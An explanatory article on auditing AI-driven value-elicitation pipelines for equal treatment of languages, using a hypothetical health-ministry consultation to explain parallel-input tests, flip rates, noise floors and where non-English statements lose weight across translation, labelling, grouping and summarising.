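# Auditing value-elicitation pipelines for equal treatment of languages

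## What the pipelines do and what fidelity means

A value-elicitation pipeline turns many people's statements of what they value into labels, themes, summaries or rankings through a series of steps. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work, translating, sorting and condensing the statements and sometimes ranking them. An audit for equal treatment of languages tests whether statements with the same meaning produce the same results when written in different languages, such as English, Spanish or Tagalog.

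### Why organisations use language models for this

Some organisations want public guidance on AI itself. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* collects values and preferences from around the world to steer model development and AI policy. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 70 languages, and Anthropic says one use of the answers is to shape how it builds Claude. Governments also have to handle large numbers of responses. The European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, drew 4,325 responses in 2025, too many to analyse by hand in practice, according to *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026).

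The older methods are slow and expensive. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, *Position*, 2026), while open comment periods attract many people but leave officials with large amounts of often duplicate text. A model can read, categorise and distil this material, which would otherwise take teams of trained facilitators. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million; its own first pilot, with 1,200 participants in 68 countries and 8 languages, cost 10 to 100 times less. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, reports in its *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* that using its toolkit to find the topics in about 1,000 statements, sort the statements and summarise them cost under a dollar in April 2025.

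Much of that saving comes from no longer having a person read the answers partway through the process. No small research team could read all the answers in 70 languages anyway. But if the model misreads Swahili, there may be nobody later in the process who can notice.

### One statement, six stages

Suppose, as a running example, that a health ministry asks the public whether clinics should use an AI system to decide which patients to see first. It receives 2,000 statements: 1,400 in English, 400 in Spanish, 150 in Swahili and 50 in Tagalog. Its pipeline labels each one "support", "oppose" or "unclear".

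One participant writes, in Swahili: *Nakubali kliniki zitumie AI kupanga foleni, lakini daktari awe na neno la mwisho.* The sentence passes through six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The raw text | The tag "Swahili" |
| Translation | The text and its tag | "I agree that clinics should use AI to order the queue, but the doctor should have the last word" |
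| Labelling | The English sentence and the three permitted labels | "Support" |
| Grouping | All the labelled statements | A place in the theme "doctors keep the final decision" |
| Summarising | The statements in that theme | "Many supporters want a doctor to confirm the order" |
| Ranking | The themes, with counts or votes | Third place in the list that the ministry reads |

Language identification is the least noticeable stage, but every later stage depends on it. The language tag determines whether the text is translated and which translator receives it. Consultations produce many short answers, which give the software little text from which to identify the language.

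When pipelines translate, they usually translate into English, which becomes the pivot language for every later stage. Some pipelines have no separate translation stage. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), which compares pipelines for detecting disinformation, a multilingual model receives each document in its original language and writes its output in English. This removes a step, but the model still translates as part of another operation, so a reviewer has no translated text to check.

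Labelling schemes differ in how much of each response they keep. Anthropic gave each respondent a single main category for what they wanted from AI but allowed several for what they feared, and rated each interview's overall sentiment on a seven-point scale. Bertaglia and colleagues required the model to support every topic label with a quotation copied exactly from the submission. Using exact and approximate matching, they found 99.1% of the quotations in the source paragraphs. The quotations make labels easy to trace, but a label can still be wrong if the model puts a genuine quotation under the wrong topic.

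There are two common ways to group statements. One is to convert each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then use a clustering algorithm to group statements with similar embeddings. One of the pipelines in *From Repetition to Recognition* works this way. Jigsaw's toolkit instead asks a language model to propose topics and then assign each statement to one or more of them. On repeated runs, the toolkit assigned statements to the same topics about 90% of the time, so some statements change groups even when their wording and language stay the same.

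At the summarising stage, the model receives a batch of grouped statements and writes prose. The choice of statements matters as much as the quality of the writing. For example, one short section of Jigsaw's reports covers only the five subtopics with the most statements, and the parts on common ground and differences of opinion leave out any statement with fewer than 20 votes. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used a more cautious design in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, working with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Their model extracted the distinct ideas from a set of statements, then drafted a polished version of each idea, with instructions to preserve the participants' own words and phrases.

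Ranking can be a plain count of statements per theme. It can also rest on votes. One of the measures that Konya and colleagues used is max-min agreement. Write *a*(*s*, *G*) for the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*; the statement's score is then the lowest such share across all the groups:

*a*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) = min<sub>*G*</sub> *a*(*s*, *G*)

A statement with 95% agreement on one side and 40% on the other scores 40% and ranks below a statement with 70% on both. Participants vote on only a sample of the statements, and a statistical method infers the missing votes. In this process ranking came before summarising, because the model drafted its text only from the statements with the broadest support. The order of the six stages therefore varies between pipelines, and it changes the effect an error can have. Where participants vote on translations of each other's statements,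 a statement can lose votes because it was translated clumsily, and the reason will not be visible in the tally.

### Processing fidelity

Processing fidelity is the degree to which the pipeline's output keeps what a statement said, equally well in every language. To apply this definition, an auditor needs an account of what a statement says, and can use the one in a study of summaries of European Parliament debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) broke each speech down into the issue it raised, the position it took, the arguments for that position and any proposals. The Swahili sentence has an issue (the queue), a position (in favour) and a proposal (the doctor decides in the end), but no argument.

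Every pipeline discards some information because its purpose is to condense. The label "support" loses the doctor's last word, as it would in the English version of the sentence. The ministry might regret such a coarse label, but it is equally coarse for both languages. Treatment is unequal when the English sentence gets "support" and the Swahili one gets "unclear". A pipeline that garbled all four languages to the same extent would treat them equally, but it would still fail the definition because it would keep very little of what people said.

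Two related questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is whether a model's own opinions change with the language of the prompt. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 48 Swiss federal votes to language models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral's model did so on 50.0%. A model in a pipeline handles other people's votes instead of casting its own, and it can mistranslate a participant even if its own opinions are the same in every language.

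The other issue is whether a survey question means the same thing in each language. Suppose the ministry had asked about "privacy", and the Tagalog questionnaire had used a word closer to "secrecy". Tagalog speakers would then have answered a different question. A faithful pipeline would preserve that misunderstanding along with their answers, because even careful processing can't repair a fault in the questionnaire.

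### Dropped, distorted or given less weight

A pipeline can lose a statement in three ways: by dropping it from the output, changing its meaning, or conveying it correctly but giving it less weight than it should.

In the simplest case, an answer disappears. A participant answers in two words of Tagalog, language identification returns no tag, and the pipeline drops the answer. Working pipelines contain filters that could have this effect. Bertaglia and colleagues discarded pages of attached documents that had fewer than 30 words after cleaning, then scored the remaining paragraphs on their length and their proportions of letters and digits. The system withheld paragraphs that scored as "noisy" from the model, but recorded each one so that users can look it up. Short answers typed into the web form bypassed these checks. A word-count rule can affect languages unequally even when it is the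 same for all of them. For example, the Swahili sentence about the clinics has 13 words and its English translation has 19.

Human readers miss contributions too. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, observes that institutions may disregard responses from people who do not know the conventions of official writing. Unequal treatment therefore predates language models, and a fair evaluation compares a pipeline with the process it replaced as well as with an ideal one.

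A pipeline distorts a Spanish participant's statement if it files *No me opongo*, "I do not object", under "oppose". The ministry then counts this person on the wrong side, which skews the tally more than a missing statement would.

Cunningham and colleagues call these two kinds of loss inclusion bias (systematic omission) and hallucination bias (systematic misrepresentation). They found that the summaries were less faithful to speeches in languages with less online text. They had expected the gap to close when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, but it did not, perhaps because those translations had already lost information by passing through an intermediate language. When a speaker spoke in the debate mattered more than which language they used. The sample held few speeches in the smallest languages, so the size of the language penalty is less certain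 than its existence.

Loss of weight is the hardest kind to spot, because each statement looks right when a reviewer checks it alone. For example, the Swahili sentence may get the correct label and theme, but the summary may mention its point in half a clause at the end while similar points from English speakers fill the opening paragraph. Weight can also be lost if the pipeline asks a model to score statements for importance. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that models acting as graders gave the same content average scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points apart on a five-point scale, depending only on the language. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were towards the bottom. The study concerns grading, not public consultations, but a gap of that size could reorder a ranking in which scores are close. The results are also a reason not to assume that the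 smaller language always loses.

Statements can gain or lose weight for reasons unrelated to language. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from participants in the United States and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority viewpoints. Suppose most of the 50 Tagalog speakers oppose the ministry's plan and most of the 1,400 English speakers favour it. If the summary under-represents the Tagalog statements, the cause might be their language or their minority position. An auditor can tell the two apart only by comparing statements that express the same opinion in different languages.

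### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The ministry's contractor might report a single number, the share of the 2,000 statements that received the correct label. Since 1,400 of the statements are in English, that number depends mostly on how the pipeline handles English. The pipeline could mislabel every Tagalog statement and the number would barely change.

The figure also depends on what the contractor counts. A statement dropped at language identification never receives a label, so it can't be counted as mislabelled. If the contractor divides by the number of labelled statements, dropping difficult input makes the pipeline look more accurate. Similarly, a clear statement labelled "unclear" stays in the database but counts as neither support nor opposition, so it won't appear in a count of errors that includes only support read as opposition, or the reverse.

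A label score also doesn't cover what happens afterwards, in the summary. An overall score for the summary can rate a distorted version above an accurate one, as Cunningham and colleagues illustrate with a toy debate about office spending. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste, and Ringo would rather have pastries. A faithful summary of the debate scored 0.79 on BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 and one that left Ringo out scored 0.71, but a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

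They then reconstructed each speaker's position from the summary and compared it with what that speaker had actually said. Averaged over the three speakers, the faithful summary scored 0.77 and the paraphrase 0.56, while the swap fell to 0.50 and the omission to 0.51, so the faulty summaries now ranked last. An average over speakers can still hide poor scores for one language, so in the ministry's consultation the auditor would have to score each participant's statement and keep the English, Spanish, Swahili and Tagalog results separate.

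## Testing with the same statement in several languages

In a parallel-input test, an auditor gives the pipeline the same opinion in several languages, so differences of opinion can't explain a mismatch in the results. A mismatch can still come from the particular wording or from chance, and much of the work in a good test is separating those from the effect of the language.

### Building the parallel set

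The test has five steps:

1. Write or choose audit items, which are statements whose correct label is agreed in advance.
2. Produce a version of each item in every language of the consultation. The versions together form a parallel set.
3. Have speakers who did not produce the versions confirm that they express the same opinion equally firmly.
4. Run every version through the whole pipeline with the same settings.
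5. Compare the outputs item by item.

The health ministry's auditor might start with 200 statements about AI in clinics. The set needs difficult statements such as "I do not object" and "only if a doctor checks it", because a pipeline will rarely misinterpret a simple one like "I support this plan".

When test items are written in several languages, no language has to serve as the original. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, first fixed the meaning and correct answer of each item. Researchers with native-level English and Chinese then wrote both versions from that specification. The team had no comparable Spanish speaker and used GPT-5.4 and Google Translate for the Spanish versions. It lists this as a limitation.

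Independent speakers are needed because translation can change the correct label. *XNLIeu* (2024), a Basque test set, records a machine translation that turned "No, I live off campus" into a sentence meaning "I don't live off campus". If the audit included an item like that, a pipeline that labelled both versions correctly would appear to have made a mistake. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) tested twelve multilingual models and found none that reliably preserved stance in every translation direction they tried. Consultations about values often cover culturally sensitive subjects, where translation is particularly likely to change the label, according to *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026).

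Faulty items may also cluster in one language. An independent check of the machine-translated material for *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in 16 languages, flagged 19 problems in Swahili, more than in any other language. An auditor who left such errors in place would blame the pipeline for faults in the test.

Software can catch some translation errors. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated 419 test items into Chinese and checked the translations for empty fields, severe shortening and changed numbers. These checks flagged 19 items, but a translation that reverses a sentence's meaning can pass all three.

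It is easy to run the language versions under different settings by mistake. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) at first found that two families of models reacted differently to rewritten Chinese questions. The finding disappeared when they fixed their script, which had printed the answer letters twice in one condition ("A. A."). They also compared answer keys and found two history items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions.

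### Where the statements come from

Auditors most often create the test statements by translating them from English. This is quick, but the translations often keep English sentence patterns and don't read like a native speaker's writing, a style linguists call translationese. This can make an audit too lenient. If the Swahili test statements follow English patterns, the pipeline may translate them back into English more accurately than it translates the statements Swahili speakers submit in actual use.

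Translating the parts of an item separately can also make them inconsistent. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, had a model translate questions and candidate answers separately, because the model tended to correct the wrong answers when it was given the question. The translations were then inconsistent in grammatical gender and in whether years were written in digits or words. Speakers of the languages fixed most of these inconsistencies. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) describes a related fault in XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where translators handled the two sentences separately and many of the shared words that the test relied on were lost.

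Even a good translation is only one of several possible wordings. *Clash of Languages* used one fixed translation per language and acknowledges that its results therefore mix the effect of the language with the effect of that wording. Two independent translations of each item would let an auditor separate the two effects.

Another option is to write the items first in languages other than English and then translate them. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and Coria Meglioli, 2025) describes a translation test set that linguists wrote in eight such languages, adding English translations, context and notes on how formal each text was. The set now covers 275 languages, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that translation companies working only from English delivered poorer translations at higher cost. Starting from other languages, including Swahili, made the work easier. *COILD* (2026), a collection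 of parallel texts in Indian languages, starts from text written in those languages, uses Hindi and Tamil as pivots, and reports better translation quality than with English as the pivot.

Translating from Swahili into English makes the English versions stilted instead. For the ministry, a reasonable compromise would be to have English speakers write half of the items and Swahili speakers the other half. If the results differ between the halves, the direction of translation is probably affecting them.

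Public records offer real political opinions with professional translations. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) assembled 72,234 sentences from European Parliament debates of 2009 to 2011, each in 21 languages, and recorded the language the speaker used. The raw archive needed heavy cleaning because only 37,799 of its 191,921 speeches existed in all 21 languages, and many supposed translations were copies of the original.

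Other drawbacks are harder to remove. Parliament's translators have often worked through a third language, and models may have seen these old public texts in training, although Lerner and Yvon found little sign of this: only 0.2% of one model's translations matched the official version exactly. Parliamentary speech is also far more formal than a comment typed into a web form, and the collection has no Swahili or Tagalog. All five models that Lerner and Yvon tested translated speeches from the large parties of left and right better than those from outsiders such as the European United Left, though differences in topic explain part of the gap. An auditor who picked only mainstream speeches would probably get too favorable a result.

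### How much does a translated style matter?

Many standard test sets for language models are translations from English, and some researchers suspect that leftover English cues inflate the scores. Lin and colleagues tried to measure this effect for Chinese in four ways.

One study translated Chinese questions back into English and compared three models' scores on these back-translations with their scores on the English originals. The models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on the originals (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without one model whose answers the software often failed to read, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Rating the questions for English cues gave no useful result, because a single language model did the rating and only 26 questions had complete scores.

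Two of the three models optimised for Chinese scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on translated questions than on questions from Chinese regional exams, while the English-centred models scored about the same on both. The two sets of questions cover different material, so the difference may have little to do with translation.

A rewriting test came closest to an audit of equal treatment. A language model put 119 translated questions into more natural Chinese without changing their content. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on average, but the interval included zero. It rose by 10.3 points on questions thought to carry a strong English residue and fell by 1.5 on those with little. The translated style seems to have lowered the models' accuracy here, not inflated it as suspected.

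The gain of 10.3 points is less reliable than it looks. The strong-residue group consisted of questions that all the English-centred models had answered correctly in English but at least one had got wrong in Chinese. Models tend to score better on any second attempt at questions chosen because they failed them the first time. The rewrites were also imperfect. One of the researchers passed 49 of 50 sampled rewrites, but a second checker passed only 46, objecting, for example, to a confusion between half-sisters and step-sisters. On the rewrites that both accepted, the average gain was 0.9 points.

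An auditor therefore can't correct for translated style by subtracting a standard amount. It would be more useful to have the independent speakers mark each item as natural or stilted, and then to compare results for the two kinds of item.

### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of parallel pairs whose label or ranking changes when only the language changes:

flip rate = pairs with different results ÷ all pairs

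Suppose the ministry's auditor runs 200 English–Swahili pairs and 30 get different labels, a flip rate of 15%. Some of those labels might have changed anyway, because a model can respond differently to two English versions of a sentence, or even to the same sentence on a second run. The auditor therefore has someone reword the 200 English statements in English and runs the new versions. Twelve labels change, so the noise floor is 6% and the excess for Swahili is 9 percentage points.

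To check whether that excess could be luck, the auditor can count the statements that flipped in only one comparison, since both comparisons start from the same 200 statements. In the least favourable case, no statement flipped in both, and the counts are 30 and 12. If Swahili and rewording were equally disruptive, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. Of the 30, 24 weaken opposition, for instance by turning "oppose" into "unclear", and 6 strengthen it. If the language had no systematic effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact sign test adds up the chances of every split at least as lopsided as 24 to 6, in either direction:

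*p* = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] ÷ 2<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.001

Here C(30,*k*) is the number of ways *k* of the 30 flips can strengthen opposition. A result this unlikely suggests that the ministry is undercounting Swahili-speaking opponents. With a 15–15 split, the totals would have been about right, but the pipeline would still have mislabelled at least one version of each of 30 statements.

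Researchers usually call this calculation the exact McNemar test. For pipelines with three labels, the Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether the total for each label differs between languages.

Published flip rates are often higher than the one in this example. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translate the posts into English and label them again. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. The models labeled 2.4% to 9.9% of posts as normal in Urdu but as hateful or offensive in English.

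The study did not measure a noise floor by rewording posts, but one of its side experiments comes close. In it, 125 posts were translated with two other systems, and three of the models labeled the results. The two English translations of a post received different labels 14% to 23% of the time. Much of the instability may therefore come from wording and translation quality, and one of the two systems translated Urdu poorly.

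Yin's results show why an audit should report both how often choices change and in which direction. Four judge models, which are language models used to grade other models' output, chose the better of two answers to a task. Presenting the material in Chinese, or in a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their choices. Swapping the order of the answers in English changed a similar share, 12.1% on average. But all four judges were less accurate in Chinese than in English, and exact tests showed that chance was unlikely to explain the difference for any of them.

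Swapping the answers changed more choices in Chinese (14.9%) than in English, and more still in mixed text (18.1%). The noise floor can differ between languages, so an auditor should reword the Swahili items as well as the English ones. If rewording changes the Swahili answers more often, the pipeline is less reliable for Swahili speakers, which is itself unequal treatment.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of automatic descriptions of what happens inside language models, offers a useful design. It pairs each of 300 sentences with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of similar length, in every language and script. The unrelated sentences show how often results would agree by chance. If the ministry's pipeline labels 70% of statements "support", 20% "oppose" and 10% "unclear", two statements picked at random will get different labels 46% of the time.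 A flip rate near 46% would mean that the Swahili labels were almost unrelated to what people wrote.

The paraphrases need checking too. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) warns against assuming that paraphrases carry identical information. Heavy rewording raises the noise floor and can hide a real language effect, while changing only one word per sentence sets it too low.

An audit also needs a rule for missing results. When Barmettler put Swiss votes to language models, Mistral's model refused 42% of the Romansh questions. It voted yes on 82% of the questions it answered, but that share falls to about 48% if refusals count as no. A pipeline audit should count a statement as a flip if it gets a label in English but none in Swahili.

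### Changing one language at a time

A labelling request can use different languages for the instructions, the statement and the answer. The ministry's pipeline might receive an English instruction and a Swahili statement and return an English label. If the auditor changes all three languages at once and the label flips, the auditor can't tell which change mattered.

Zhan and colleagues varied each of these separately. They tested 20 models on 90 basic items in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. The tasks were to recognise an opinion behind ironic wording, pick out the final valid detail from a text full of corrections, and describe a change of plan. An answer succeeded only if it had the right meaning, was in the right language and followed the required format.

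The success rate depended most on the language of the answer. It was 81.9% for answers in English, 71.1% in Spanish and 70.6% in Chinese, a range of 11.3 points. Changing the language of the content moved the rate by 2.9 points, and changing the language of the instructions moved it by 1.8.

Strict marking explains part of the gap between languages. For example, a Chinese answer containing "Room 327" failed because of the English word. On a subset of the answers, a looser rule raised the Spanish rate from 55.0% to 63.7% but left the Chinese rate almost unchanged. Scores for meaning alone were also lower in Spanish (88.5%) and Chinese (85.1%) than in English (94.2%), though a language model assigned many of those scores.

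When the task called for a short detail such as a time or a name, the range shrank to 5.2 points. A one-word label is similarly short, so the output language may matter little for labelling, though it could matter a great deal if the ministry sends participants a summary in Swahili.

The small effect of the content language is only limited reassurance, because the study covers three widely used languages and an average success rate can stay level while individual answers change in both directions. Kara-Isitt and colleagues kept the instructions and labels in English, changed only the language of the posts and still found many flips. That is the test for the ministry to run first. Runs with translated instructions or translated output make sense only if the real pipeline uses them. Even then, the ministry can't tell from a flip which stage caused it.

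### When translating first makes things worse

Translating everything into English first makes sense if models work best in English. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 300 reader comments from the website of RTL, Luxembourg's national broadcaster. They split the comments into 1,524 sentences and labelled each with any belief about language it expressed, such as that Luxembourgish is dying out or that newcomers must learn it. Models then labelled the original sentences and their German, French and English translations from Google Translate. The instructions were always in English.

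The table gives each model's weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 (higher is better) that accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

| Model | Luxembourgish | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| Magistral Small | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.462 |

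GPT-5 did best on the English translations, while DeepSeek did best on the original text and worst on English. If a contractor replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek, translating into English could make the results worse instead of better. The differences are small, however, and the study has no noise floor to compare them with. The task is also hard for people. The two human labellers initially agreed on 78% of the sentences they both labelled.

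Better translations did not help much either. The researchers corrected about 700 of the sentences by hand. The corrected and uncorrected sets contain different sentences, so each set of translations should be compared with its own Luxembourgish originals. GPT-5 scored 3.2 points higher in English than in Luxembourgish with uncorrected translations, but only 0.3 points higher with corrected ones. DeepSeek scored about 2 points lower in English in both sets.

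Milano and colleagues suggest that translation helps less because models can probably use their knowledge of German and French to read Luxembourgish. Translation may also lose social meaning. Writers of Luxembourgish don't all follow a standard spelling, and a writer's spelling can express an attitude to the language. Translation into standard English removes that. The researchers conclude that keeping the original text seems more appropriate.

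That advice may not carry over to languages without such well-resourced relatives. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite 2024 work by Dey and others in which translating three South Asian languages into English first gave better results. The ministry would have to test both approaches with its own model on Swahili and Tagalog.

### Consistent but wrong

An audit of the ministry's four languages can report a flip rate for each pair of languages or, as Barmettler did, the share of items treated alike in every language. That share falls as languages are added. If each of four versions has an independent 5% chance of receiving a stray label, only about 81% of the items will get the same label in all four.

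Comparing rankings requires a different measure. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) had models rank the possible answers to multiple-choice questions and calculated how closely the rankings matched between languages. An auditor could compare ranked lists of themes in the same way.

Lim and colleagues also separated shared correct answers from shared mistakes, both of which count as successes in a measure of consistency. On one set of exam-style questions, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model they tested had an average accuracy of 47.8%. When it got a question wrong in one language, it gave the same wrong answer in another language 44% of the time on average.

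The ministry's 200 pairs could hide the same problem. Suppose that a comparison with the agreed labels gives these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions correct | 150 |
| Only the English version correct | 22 |
| Only the Swahili version correct | 4 |
| Both wrong, with different labels | 4 |
| Both wrong, with the same label | 20 |

The three middle rows make up the 30 flips. Accuracy is 86% in English and 77% in Swahili. The flip rate doesn't count the 20 pairs in the last row, although the pipeline misread both versions. These pairs might include "I do not object", labelled "oppose" in both languages. A pipeline that labelled every statement "unclear" would have a flip rate of zero.

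With agreed labels, the auditor can also check whether changing the language makes correct judgments incorrect more often than the reverse. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports this breakdown for a grading model. In languages with little training data, 10.5% of the model's judgments went from correct in English to incorrect, and 1.4% went from incorrect to correct.

Summaries have no single correct wording, so they are harder to compare. *Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) translates each non-English output into English, then checks how many of its claims appear in the English output and how many of the English output's claims appear in it. Translation adds noise to these scores, since English texts translated into another language and back scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against the originals, depending on the language, instead of a perfect 1. The method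 also treats the English output as the reference. If the English summary leaves out the condition that a doctor must have the last word, a Swahili summary that correctly keeps it loses points.

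## Finding the stage where non-English input loses weight

When two versions of a statement get different results, the auditor knows that something went wrong but not at which stage. The health ministry could pay for a better translator and then discover that the fault was in the grouping. Checking each stage also matters because losses that seem negligible at one stage can add up across several.

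Suppose each stage preserves 99% of the English statements that reach it and 96% of the Swahili ones. After five stages, the surviving shares are:

English: 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.95  Swahili: 0.96<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.82

A difference of 3 percentage points per stage has grown to almost 14. A contractor who tested each stage separately might have accepted 96% every time.

The calculation assumes that the losses at different stages are unrelated. In practice, the same awkward sentences may cause errors at several stages, which would make the total loss smaller than calculated. A later stage can also correct an earlier error, for instance if the labelling model infers what a clumsy translation was meant to say.

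### Speech and length limits

Some consultations accept spoken answers, which adds a transcription stage at the start. *Beyond WER* (2025), a study of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, notes that the amount of training data varies by orders of magnitude between languages. Transcripts in languages with little data contain more errors and are more likely to include invented text. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two systems that transcribe individual speech sounds. Their average error rate was 0.415 for English, Spanish and French, and 0.565 for eight languages with fewer resources, including Hindi, Arabic and Shona.

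A single misheard word can change the meaning of a sentence. In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. One transcriber turned "What causes ringworm?" into something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and the system answered "heat" instead of "fungus". In another case, a model that worked directly from the recording named Telangana's state festival when asked for its state fruit, apparently because it confused the similar Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival". This kind of error is harder to notice because the result still makes sense.

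Length limits affect written answers too. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually train tokenizers, the software that splits the text, on mostly English material, so the same content tends to need more tokens in other languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measures this with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The tokenization premium of a language is:

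premium = tokens needed in that language ÷ tokens needed for the same content in English

With a premium of 2, only half as much content fits within a given token limit. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), languages with few speakers have low premiums if they use the Latin script, but many that use other scripts have high ones. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less than half as many as English with that of multilingual BERT, another older model.

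Such a low count can mean that the tokenizer discarded text. Câmara found that one Brazilian tokenizer replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a marker for "unknown", which made the text look short.

The most widely cited premiums, of up to 15, date from 2023. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) measure premiums again because developers have since released new tokenizers, some with much larger vocabularies. The ministry should therefore count tokens with the tokenizer its own pipeline uses.

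A one-sentence answer in Swahili or Tagalog, which both use the Latin script, will rarely reach a limit by itself. The risk is greater when the pipeline sends statements to the summarising model in batches. If a Swahili statement takes 1.5 times as many tokens as its English equivalent, a batch with room for 300 English statements holds only 200 Swahili ones. Longer submissions can exceed the limit on their own. In *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates*, Dhanapala, Daishika and colleagues (2026) rejected one embedding model partly because its 512-token limit would have cut short 35–40% of the speeches. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the share fell below 3%.

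### Translation and labelling

A correct translation can still lose information that the original language supplied. One of the Telugu questions was about "our country's first satellite". Given the question in Telugu, the model took "our country" to mean India and correctly answered "Aryabhata". Given a human translation into English, it answered "Sputnik". Similarly, a Swahili speaker's complaint about "our clinics" may concern one district, but a reader of the English translation could think it was about the whole country.

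Labelling can change with the language even when the instructions stay the same, as the flip rates for Urdu posts showed. The code that extracts the label from the model's reply is a less obvious risk. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined a multilingual benchmark on which Google's Gemma 3 27B had scored 98.4% in English and 45.2% in Bengali. The original code had failed to extract many correct Bengali answers. Better extraction rules raised the Bengali score to 86.4% and left the English score unchanged.

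If the ministry's software records an unreadable reply as "unclear", an opinion is lost because of a formatting problem. The contractor can easily check for this by saving the raw replies and counting the unreadable ones for each language.

### Grouping by language instead of meaning

Grouping statements by their embeddings works only if statements with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Multilingual embeddings also carry information about the language of the text, which can affect their similarity more than meaning does.

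Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *LANGSAE EDITING* with 488 passages, each in ten languages. For every question, a search based purely on meaning would find the relevant passage in all ten. When the question was in Chinese, the top 20 results from multilingual-e5-large, a widely used embedding model, contained on average 17 unrelated Chinese passages and fewer than 3 of the 10 relevant ones. For English questions, it retrieved about 7 of the 10.

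*Steering beyond Language* (2026) shows the same tendency in a plot of 1,500 sentences in eight languages. The points cluster by language, and translations of the same sentence lie far apart. The embeddings came from Llama 2, an old model that, unlike the one Kim and colleagues tested, was not built to compare texts across languages. The plot therefore probably shows an unusually bad case.

In the ministry's consultation, this could separate Swahili statements about doctors having the final say from English ones making the same point. The Swahili statements might then form their own theme, too small to appear in the report.

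The Sri Lankan study offers some counter-evidence. Dhanapala and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on 19,553 speeches in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and most of the resulting 30 broad topics contained more than one language. An older method based on word counts had split the topics by language. However, the algorithm can leave a speech out of every group if few others resemble it, and it left out 6,921 speeches, or 35.4%. An auditor would want to know which languages those were in, but can't tell from the quality-check sample, because 273 of its 300 speeches were in Sinhala.

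The algorithm forms cleaner groups than a method that places every speech. In a test on 288 speeches, its groups scored 0.67 for purity, compared with 0.35 for the other method, but it left out 41.7% of the speeches. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) uses the same algorithm on contributions to a French citizen consultation, so this kind of loss isn't confined to parliamentary archives.

A high similarity score between languages can also mislead an auditor. One embedding model in the Sri Lankan study gave speeches on the same topic in different languages an average similarity of 0.83, the highest of the four models. But its average for all pairs of speeches was 0.91. The model gave nearly all pairs high scores, so the 0.83 was no evidence that it had matched the meaning.

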